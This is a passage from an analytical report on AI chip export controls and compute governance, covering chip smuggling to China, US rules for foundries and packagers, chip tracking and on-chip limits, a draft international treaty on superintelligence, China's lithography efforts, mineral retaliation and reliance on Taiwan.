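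Smuggling gives Chinese companies another source of chips, but its scale is uncertain. American authorities have accused three employees of the server maker Super Micro of illegally selling chips to China, and have reportedly investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. It is hard to estimate the total from such cases, but Epoch AI's figures give a rough ceiling. If around 16 million H100-equivalents were working worldwide at the end of 2025 and about 10 per cent were in China, China had some 1.6 million, about as many as Google DeepMind alone was using. Smuggled chips can make up only part of that, because it also includes Chinese-made accelerators and chips Nvidia sold legally. The ceiling would be higher if Epoch's estimate misses chips that disappeared on the way to another country.

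### Deny more, or keep selling

Supporters of tighter controls argue that China has gained most from gaps between the existing ones. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, recommends banning sales of important tools to all of China instead of to named companies, and extending the ban to allies' products if those allies do not impose the same ban themselves. FDD Action, an advocacy group in Washington, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

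The buying spree supports their argument about timing, since at least half of China's DUV machines arrived after 2023, while three governments were tightening their rules step by step. The same purchases weaken the case for banning new sales now, because China has already stocked up. Restricting servicing is therefore the more powerful measure. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, and ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year. But most of the engineers servicing them are Chinese, and many would change employer. ChinaTalk expects spare parts to be a harder problem for China, especially the lasers that supply a DUV machine's light, although a Beijing company might provide replacements.

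Supporters of continued chip exports argue that the United States gains more from keeping foreign developers dependent on American technology than from denying them access. If Chinese and other foreign developers build their models on American chips and software, the argument goes, they will keep buying American products, and Chinese chipmakers will have fewer customers to pay for their next generation of chips. Opponents of the GAIN AI Act made this case when they called for more exports of the whole American "AI technology stack".

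This argument depends on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or short of capacity. If Huawei could sell more accelerators than SMIC can make, each Nvidia chip sold to China adds to China's compute and takes little business from Huawei. SMIC's low yields suggest this is the case today. But Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors, which is the change that supporters of selling predict. Export controls may therefore reduce China's compute now but give Chinese chipmakers better customers later.

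The argument is weaker for machines than for chips. A buyer of accelerators has to buy again every few years, while a buyer of lithography machines can make chips for decades, so someone can consistently support selling Nvidia's products and oppose selling ASML's. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, believes that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, thinks a ban would speed that up. BIS notes that Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so the ambition predates export controls, although controls have made it more urgent.

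Other critics worry mainly about damage outside AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Chinese memory makers could also help lower the high price of ordinary memory, but they would need the same machines. Disputes over export rules have disrupted car production before. CSIS reports that American pressure over export rules in September 2025 contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of older chips. China retaliated, and Honda had to stop production at plants in Mexico.

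Toolmakers would also lose money that pays for research. Dassen estimates that a full servicing ban would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. That is several times the usual estimates of what ASML earns from servicing machines in China, so Dassen is presumably counting lost sales too. ASML could bear the loss more easily than a few years ago. China's share of its sales is already falling, from 29 per cent in 2025 to about 20 per cent this year, while ASML's total sales are at a record and demand for EUV machines exceeds what it can build. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China for a larger share of their revenue and have no monopoly like ASML's in EUV machines.

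China rejects the premise that these controls are about security. In July, its government denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports. It also adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore violate Chinese law by complying with American law.

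### Evidence that would separate these views

If the MATCH Act passes and Washington refuses most servicing licences, the output of SMIC's advanced lines should show within about 18 months whether local engineers and parts suppliers can keep the machines running. A steep fall would support the case for denying servicing, while steady output would mean that the ban had lost ASML its customers for little gain. Yields and working hours per machine would be better measures than the number of machines, because fabs can take parts from some machines to keep others running.

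Comparing Huawei's sales when Chinese companies can freely buy a good Nvidia chip with its sales when they can't would best show whether selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers. If Huawei sells everything it makes in both cases, American sales are not holding it back. If its orders fall whenever Nvidia's chips are available, the argument for dependence is stronger. H200 sales could have allowed this comparison, but they have been too brief and interrupted for a good test, and Beijing can distort the result by telling companies what to buy.

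The effect of the remote-access rule should appear first in release dates. Moonshot would normally release its next major model around January 2027. A delay would be stronger evidence that the rule is working if Chinese developers that train mainly on chips in China kept to their schedules, since the safeguards against distillation affect both groups.

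## Chip factories as checkpoints

A government can use the supply chain to learn who is buying chips (Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect) or to attach conditions to sales, rather than blocking them with export controls. When BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of some advanced chips to China, its terms in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product at half of what the maker ships to American customers and required buyers to check who was using the chips remotely.

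Chip factories are practical checkpoints because there are so few of them. Fewer than two dozen plants could make chips finer than 14 nm in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Every accelerator passes through one of these plants and then through a packaging line. After that, accelerators are spread among server makers, resellers and data centres, where they are much harder to count.

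### The January 2025 rule for foundries and packagers

A foundry knows who its customers are but may not know how powerful their chips are. From October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS (2025) explains that this failed to catch some customers because chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the export limits, and a customer could understate a chip's performance. The foundry's contract might forbid it to examine the design file, which is a poor guide to performance anyway. A customer could also order modest dies and have another company combine them into a powerful package.

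BIS therefore turned to facts that a customer can't easily misstate. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can estimate the number of transistors from the size of the die:

transistor count = transistors per mm² for that process × die area in mm²

If a process fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre, a 450 mm² die has 45 billion, which is below the old warning level. Two of these dies in one package have 90 billion, more than the 80 billion in an H100.

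Under the rule, a foundry or packager must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if its process is 16/14 nm or finer, or if its transistors are three-dimensional rather than flat. It then needs a licence to ship the chip unless one of these conditions applies:

- **A trusted designer.** The designer is "approved", meaning that the US government has vetted it, or "authorized". An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country friendly to the United States, has no parent company in a country under an American arms embargo, and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS.
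- **A foundry's attestation.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **A packager's attestation.** An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet, and the list of packagers had 24. A trusted designer only has to attest that its chip is below the performance limits, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

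Foundries that make controlled chips for authorized designers report the designer's name, the products and the quantities to BIS every quarter. They also fill in a vetting form that covers warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying or who gives a freight company as the final destination. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while they work with many designers and packagers.

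The reports leave out approved designers, who design most of the world's accelerators. The rule helps BIS spot a front company ordering chips for someone else, but the government cannot use it to count AI chips.

Authorized status was always meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for full approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Applicants keep their authorized status for 180 days after applying, so a company that applies on the last day has until 29 June 2027 to win approval.

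### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the routes

The November 2026 rule, best known for requiring licences for remote access, also closed both attestation routes to many designers. National Law Review reports that the change affects any designer located in, or with its ultimate parent in, a country from one of several groups that BIS considers risky, including China. It also affects designers with the same ties to the five countries, including Malaysia, for which the rule introduced export licences. These designers now generally have to be approved or authorized.

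The 2025 rule bars companies with a Chinese parent from both authorized status and full approval. A Chinese designer of an ordinary phone chip therefore now appears to need a licence, whereas previously its foundry could vouch for the chip's transistor count. A Malaysian start-up has to seek full approval because companies headquartered in Malaysia don't qualify for authorized status.

The November rule also closes a legal gap. The 2025 rule had relied on the abandoned diffusion rule to make its licence requirement worldwide. The November rule formally rescinds the diffusion rule and creates a separate licence requirement for controlled chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chips are going.

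### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the American industry by revenue, accepted the need for export controls but asked for changes to the 2025 rule. Its most convincing objection was that a foundry needs the packager's attestation before it ships the wafers, when the packager has nothing to examine and can only attest to a plan. The association wanted BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packagers. BIS could have met the objection and kept the check by asking for the attestation after packaging.

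The association also wanted to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it thought unlikely to be useful for training AI. But nine dies just below that limit would together have more transistors than an H100. The association offered not to exempt chips with high-bandwidth memory or similar capabilities, such as direct die-to-die connections, and that would solve much of this problem.

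Two other requests concerned small batches: test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes, and wafers on which several customers share the cost of prototypes. A shared wafer run typically yields only a few hundred dies of each design. The association suggested a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer per run. BIS would also need a yearly limit to stop a customer from booking run after run.

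Chip designs also include dummy transistors, which do no computing but help keep the surface even during manufacturing. The association asked BIS not to count them. But the rule's formula uses only the process and the die area. To subtract the dummies, someone would have to consult the design, which the rule was meant to avoid relying on.

The association warned that export rules were pushing foreign customers, who provide about 70 per cent of the industry's revenue, towards non-American suppliers. It also said foreign packagers would take business from American companies whose overseas subsidiaries lacked approval. BIS expected the rule to add only 375 licence applications a year, but that figure does not measure lost customers.

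### A register from factory to data centre

Foundries' reports cover chips only until they leave the factory. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that would track chips from production to the organisations that use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two supporting measures. Firms along the supply chain would document every transfer and storage of components, and inspectors would visit fabs, install cameras, interview staff and audit inventories.

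Such a register works like a warehouse's books. If the records are complete, then:

chips made = chips at known sites + chips in transit or storage + chips destroyed

Any difference means that chips are missing or a record is wrong. The first number may be the hardest to check, because part of every wafer is scrap. Suppose a foundry processes 100,000 wafers a year with 60 large dies on each. If it reports a yield two percentage points below the true figure, it records 120,000 working dies as defective.

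Inspectors could catch a foundry diverting dies by counting high-bandwidth memory as well. A diverted die needs this memory and a packaging line, and other companies usually supply the memory, so the foundry would need accomplices to hide a large diversion.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A register records where a chip should be. A location check tests whether it is there. The simplest method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply comes back after t seconds, then:

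maximum distance = speed of light × t / 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km of the server. If a chip meant for Singapore were in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little because ordinary network delays can also cause it, so the system needs servers near where chips are supposed to be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

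An owner could still cheat by extracting a chip's key and putting it in a device at the approved address. The location check also does not show who is using the chip, so an accelerator in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate then put the measure in its defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had given lawmakers feedback on the package of chip bills but had not endorsed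 it.

Like the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act is now part of the final defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. Eastland reports that the text would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring could be much weaker than location tracking if it meant only that the owner kept a list, so the strength of the requirement depends heavily on how the department writes it.

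Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. This largely shows that tracking is possible when the owner cooperates, but a smuggler has a strong incentive to remove the software or falsify the locations it reports.

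### Functions built into the chip

Some proposals go further and would have the chip measure or limit its own work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026. The table gives examples from each level.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Ready to use | Cloud companies' usage records; monitoring of electricity use; inspections of data centres and fabs; analysis of trade data |
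| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip register; location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research, with no working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations; proof of how a model was trained; off-switches built into the chip |
| Idea only | Training runs that start only when several governments sign; limits in the chip on how many others it can connect to |

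The measures that are ready mostly monitor chips from outside. An H100 contains counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner might be able to alter the readings.

One design for an off-switch would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops an essential part of the chip unless a regulator has sent a new signed licence. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of those in an H100. According to the taxonomy, blocks this small may not leave enough room for protection against tampering. Another design puts all the checking in a separate processor inside a sealed case, which is easier to protect but might slow the chip.

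The taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such functions, plus another 4 years before enough chips have them. If work began now, enough chips would therefore have them between about 2032 and 2034.

Security does not have to be perfect by then. A company that wants to avoid a fee will mostly attack the software. A government with a specialised laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. The more serious danger is a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing, because every chip in the batch would have it.

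### Counting chips under an international agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, including Barnett, drafted a treaty that would make chip factories a global checkpoint. The treaty would stop anyone from building AI that is substantially better than people at every mental task until it is safe to do so.

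A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site that is open to inspection. 16 H100s running at half their rated speed on 8-bit numbers would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Monitoring would begin at the factories that make processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips were running at a declared site. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty would also allow a yearly cap on production, so that no member could build up enough chips to race ahead after leaving the treaty.

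Treaty members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of every country on the governing council, which at first would be only the United States and China. The rule for machines is stricter because they last a long time, so a country that joined, bought machines and then left could keep making chips for many years. Countries outside the treaty could normally buy neither chips nor machines, which gives them a reason to join.

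Scher and colleagues find a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could watch the gates continuously and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Accelerators are far smaller, so watching the gates would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to identify chips by features such as their large amount of high-bandwidth memory.

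Taiwan makes most of the chips but could not easily sign an agreement as a state. It already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the draft suggests a similar one.

### Why chips already sold are harder to count

New chips come from a few known factories, but a chip that has already been sold may have changed hands several times, and a smuggled one may have left no formal record. Barnett warns that governments expecting a treaty could also stockpile chips or keep them at military sites they won't open to inspectors.

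Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 or more H100s fairly easily from their buildings, heat and power lines. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think the search becomes difficult below 100. The draft treaty gives members 120 days to register every group of more than 16, but its appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones.

By one estimate, smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The upper figure looks high, because it would be well over half of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Even the lower figure matters a great deal for a ban, because 100,000 H100s working together could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

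Better training methods would make hidden chips more dangerous over time. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. This is why the treaty would also restrict some AI research.

### Secret production

A new leading-edge fab would be hard to hide because it needs EUV machines from a single supplier and takes several years to build. A country with older machines could more easily hide production in part of a declared fab that officially makes chips for cars or phones.

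Suppose such a fab processes 400,000 wafers a year and secretly uses 3 per cent of them for accelerators. At 60 dies per wafer and SMIC's reported yield of 40 per cent, it would produce 288,000 working accelerator dies. Each would be slower than a leading accelerator, but together they could train a model well above the treaty's limit. Inspectors would therefore need regular access to ordinary advanced fabs as well as those that declare they make AI chips.

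Memory would again be the best cross-check, as long as the country could not make its own. CXMT's progress in DRAM matters because a country with its own processors, memory and packaging could keep a diversion entirely within its borders.

### Trade secrets, privacy and abuse

A competitor could use production records to learn a rival's plans, and a foreign government could use them to target an attack. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors examine samples of sales records rather than the complete records.

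Sampling works well against widespread cheating. If 1 per cent of entries are false, a check of 300 random entries has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one entry in a thousand is false, the chance falls to 26 per cent. To catch a small, careful fraud, inspectors would have to see more of the records, which would leave less of them secret.

The government that runs the system could also abuse it. Officials could hold back approval from a designer they disliked, or use a chip register to find and pressure researchers. Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition, because a start-up has to file reports and wait for a decision while established firms are already on the list. An off-switch would give its operator power over hospitals, banks and armies in other countries.

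Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their treaty but argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument will persuade only readers who think such a system is likely. Safeguards against misuse do not depend on that belief, such as limiting what officials may collect and requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip.

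### Whether rivals would accept it

China and the United States might accept inspections if each feared the other's secret projects more than it valued its own. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in 2025. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as a hotline, exchanges of information about data centres and advance notice of large training runs. Counting new chips could be another early step because it would interfere little with how companies use them.

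A rival has less reason to trust the American system, because one government writes the rules, keeps the records and decides who is approved. The rules have also changed quickly. In January 2025 a designer with a Chinese parent company could still use TSMC's most advanced processes for a modest chip if TSMC vouched for it, but 22 months later it no longer could. A country that sees monitoring turn into refusal has a reason to hide its orders or build its own fabs.

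Joint control would be fairer, but if several governments had to approve each licence, any one of them could disable the others' data centres by refusing to sign. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto decisions, which would leave smaller countries with little say. Many of those countries might still join to buy accelerators, but that offer, like the one in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would do little to persuade China to join.

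## How chokepoints weaken

A country that fears losing a supplier has a reason to build a replacement, but the replacement is worth paying for only if dependence would cost more. Let K be the full cost of the replacement, including any extra running costs, R the years it takes to build, and T the number of years the country plans for. L is the loss in each year without supply, and p is the share of years in which the country expects that to happen. Building the replacement pays if:

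K < p × L × (T − R)

Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $20 billion a year, and a replacement would cost $60 billion and take five years to build. Over 15 years, the replacement would give ten years of protection. A country that expects to be cut off 5 per cent of the time would avoid $10 billion in expected losses, less than the replacement costs, so it should stay dependent. The replacement is worth building once that share passes 30 per cent. A country already under a lasting embargo would avoid about $200 billion in losses.

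Closing a chokepoint therefore raises p, which gives the buyer a reason to stop depending on it. K may also fall, because local suppliers gain customers and learn from every machine they sell and repair. Whoever closes the chokepoint also has to consider how the other side could retaliate. Friendly buyers face the same calculation, but for the risk of an earthquake or a war instead of an embargo.

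### China's own chipmaking tools

The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Bernstein expects the share to reach 52 per cent in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. To do so, it would have to nearly double in two years, after roughly tripling in the previous five.

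China is much further behind in lithography than in chipmaking tools on average. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Chinese toolmakers' share of total sales hides this gap, but a fab that can buy nine of every ten tools locally still can't make chips without the tenth.

The new Chinese machines are immersion DUV models from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has absorbed teams from older lithography firms. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* in The Straits Times. These roughly 25 machines would add about 7 per cent to the 340 or more DUV machines already in Chinese fabs. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES,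 2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered the first five by the end of July for testing in 28 nm production. Such machines could make chips with finer features by exposing the same layer more than once, if their alignment is accurate enough.

A Chinese machine also leaves its owner dependent on other imports. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). China is further along with simpler equipment. SMEE, a Shanghai toolmaker, says its latest dry DUV machines, which use older, longer wavelengths of light and no water, are in volume production with more than 90 per cent of their key parts made in China. But a Chinese analyst quoted in HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* thought it was too early to call the industry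 fully domestic, because the harder task is getting a whole line of local tools to work together at a good yield.

### The EUV prototype

In early 2025 a secret project in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine, according to a Reuters investigation in Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets. Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk.

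The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. James described it the same way in August 2026. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

Other Chinese groups are working on separate parts of the machine. In the autumn of 2026, a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts, though the source was switched off. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018. In *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Tom's Hardware compares the Chinese source with those in ASML's early machines, which delivered up to 11 watts in 2012, but suspects that Langdao measures its light before losses that ASML's figures account for.

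Forecasts for Chinese EUV differ partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Ahn Jin-ho, Hanyang University | A machine for mass production | Unlikely before about 2036 |

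In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn, a Korean EUV specialist, said a one-off demonstration was possible. Mass production also requires masks, photoresist and clean conditions inside the machine, and adjusting them all to one another takes decades of experience. ASML had its first prototype in 2001 and says commercial chips took until 2019. China should need less than 18 years because it can copy a working machine, as Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, pointed out to Reuters.

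China could also benefit from EUV machines too slow for any commercial chipmaker to buy. By the earlier estimates, supplying a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips each year takes between 1.1 and 3.4 of ASML's EUV machines. With machines a tenth as fast, it would take 11 to 34. A government willing to pay for a few dozen slow machines could add a good deal of compute if the machines were reliable and its chipmakers reached a reasonable yield. A few test chips around 2030 would not be evidence of either reliability or reasonable yield.

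### Do bans speed up substitution?

ASML's Roger Dassen expects a ban on immersion machines to speed up China's development of substitutes, while supporters of tighter controls, such as John Moolenaar, expect Beijing to build its own industry regardless. Dassen conceded in October 2026, however, that a ban "might slow down China", according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Both sides have a stake in the debate, since ASML would lose sales under a ban and Moolenaar is a sponsor of the MATCH Act.

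China's commitment to its chip industry predates the export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and named the industry a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. It is less clear whether the controls prompted its EUV project, which grew out of a six-year programme. China began recruiting chip experts aggressively from abroad in 2019, the same year the Dutch stopped the first EUV sale and Washington restricted Huawei, so the project could be a response to the controls or a continuation of the earlier policy.

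Chinese toolmakers exist because of state money, but export controls are probably much of the reason they now have customers. Chinese chipmakers kept buying foreign machines in record amounts for as long as they could, even while their government was paying for local ones. A local toolmaker needs a fab that will put up with an inferior machine and report its faults, and few fabs will do that if they can buy from ASML.

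Even if Dassen is right, a ban could still work. Suppose China would have had its own EUV machines in volume by 2040 if it had been free to buy ASML's, and the ban brings that forward to 2033. Chinese fabs would still go without EUV from 2019 to 2033, when they could have been using ASML's machines. Reuters' sources said the restrictions had slowed China for years and held back Huawei's production of advanced chips.

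A new ban on DUV machines would have a worse trade-off, because Chinese fabs already have many of them. The ban would deny the fabs less and still give Aishengna more customers. Ending ASML's servicing could even help Aishengna improve its technology. A lithography veteran who uses the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take apart the machines ASML no longer services, and study their data.

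### Minerals as retaliation

China has its own chokepoints in the refining of minerals, and it has used them mainly in answer to American measures.

| Date | American measures | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to September 2024 | Chip and tool controls in force since October 2022 | Export licences for gallium, germanium and antimony |
| December 2024 | New controls on memory and chipmaking tools | Ban on sales of the three metals and superhard materials to the United States |
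| April 2025 | Tariffs on most countries | Export controls on seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Much wider rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | October controls and the 2024 ban suspended for a year |
| November 2026 | Suspension extended to 10 January 2027 | Suspensions extended to 10 January (rare earths) and 27 January (2024 ban) |

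China's most direct reply was the ban of December 2024. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) came out on 3 December, one day after Washington announced its new chip controls. Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* cites a US Geological Survey estimate that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could reduce American output by $3.4 billion. That is about 0.01 per cent of the total, too little to force a change of policy.

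Rare earths gave China more leverage because manufacturers need them for the magnets in motors, vehicles and weapons. China's October 2025 controls also copied an American method. China claimed authority over some goods made abroad and extended its restrictions to companies' affiliates, as Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China's pause in rare-earth controls. Under the rule, a company at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List would have faced the same restrictions as its owner. The suspension affects chip controls because a listed Chinese firm can still try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Both countries' measures were only weeks old, so the deal mostly restored the position of early September 2025, though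 China also obtained tariff relief.

The truce has not stopped new American controls. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing days before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the two sides' understandings and threatened countermeasures. The ministry still extended the suspension of the minerals ban. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese trade researcher said the extension showed goodwill. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund was less positive in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need licences, sales to the American military are still banned, and the extension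 lasts only two months.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS can also bring back its own rule without further notice. If the talks fail, both governments could restore their controls in January with little preparation. That prospect weakens American chokepoints even though it gives China no new machines, because Washington now has to weigh each new control against the mineral supplies it might lose.

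China's chokepoints are probably easier to escape than those of the United States. Akimitsu gives rare-earth processing a concentration index of 8,100 and graphite processing 8,649, but finds that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are the least concentrated stage and refining is the most. Other countries could therefore rebuild refining with money and a few years' work, though China could undercut them, as with gallium. Antimony gives China even less leverage, since it mines only 36 per cent of the world's supply. By contrast, nobody has built a rival to ASML's EUV machines despite two decades of trying. China therefore has a reason to use its leverage over minerals while it lasts, while short truces would give the United States time to reduce that leverage.

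### The danger of relying on Taiwan

According to Maremonti, more than 90 per cent of leading-edge chips come from Taiwan, including virtually all the advanced processors used to train AI. Earthquakes are the most frequent threat to this supply but have so far been manageable. TSMC put its losses from the January 2025 earthquakes at about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), less than 1 per cent of its revenue for the quarter.

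A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. TSMC used roughly a tenth of the island's electricity in 2023, according to Maremonti's figures. The fabs also depend on steady imports of chemicals, gases and spare parts. A war could destroy the fabs or scatter the engineers who run them, and recovery would take far longer than after a blockade.

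Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, and a blockade about half as much. These estimates depend on assumptions about how long the disruption lasts and who joins in, and they include lost trade and financial turmoil as well as missing chips. The loss to AI is easier to express in compute. If the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales are, a year without new accelerators would reduce the stock to 40 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. Existing data centres would keep running, so the companies that already own the most chips would extend their lead.

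Some people think this dependence protects Taiwan because China will not attack if it would lose chips that its own industry needs, a theory known as the "silicon shield". Maremonti notes that Taiwan's share of China's advanced chip purchases fell from more than 61 per cent in 2020 to 53.8 per cent in 2023. Export controls also weaken this protection, since China has less to lose from the destruction of factories that may not sell it their best products. Moving production abroad could reduce the harm an attack would do to other countries, and with it their reasons to defend Taiwan.

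### Subsidised factories elsewhere

The replacement formula helps explain why governments pay for fabs that the market would not build. If a war that would cost $10 trillion is 1 per cent likely each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. Fabs elsewhere would prevent only part of that loss. If they prevented a tenth, they would be worth $10 billion a year to the world, but TSMC and its customers would receive only some of that benefit.

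The United States set aside $39 billion for chip factories in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion of it. In March 2025, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. Japan promised up to ¥1.2 trillion, about $8 billion, for two TSMC fabs in Kumamoto. The first makes older types of chip for customers such as Sony and the car industry. Japan is also paying much of the cost of Rapidus.

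The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and to double Europe's share of world production to 20 per cent by 2030. Maremonti reports that European auditors have since concluded that progress is too slow to reach the target. Germany is giving €5 billion to a TSMC joint venture in Dresden, but that fab will make chips of 12 nm and larger, mostly for cars and industry. Intel makes more advanced processors in Ireland, largely for its own products. These projects may help carmakers in the next shortage, but they will do little for the supply of accelerators.

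TSMC's Arizona fabs matter more for AI. The first has been making 4 nm chips since late 2024, including dies for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The second is due to start making 3 nm chips in 2027. TSMC has said that about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will eventually be in Arizona.

Blackwell dies made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade would also cut off most of the accelerators built from them, at least until American packaging lines open in 2028 and 2029.

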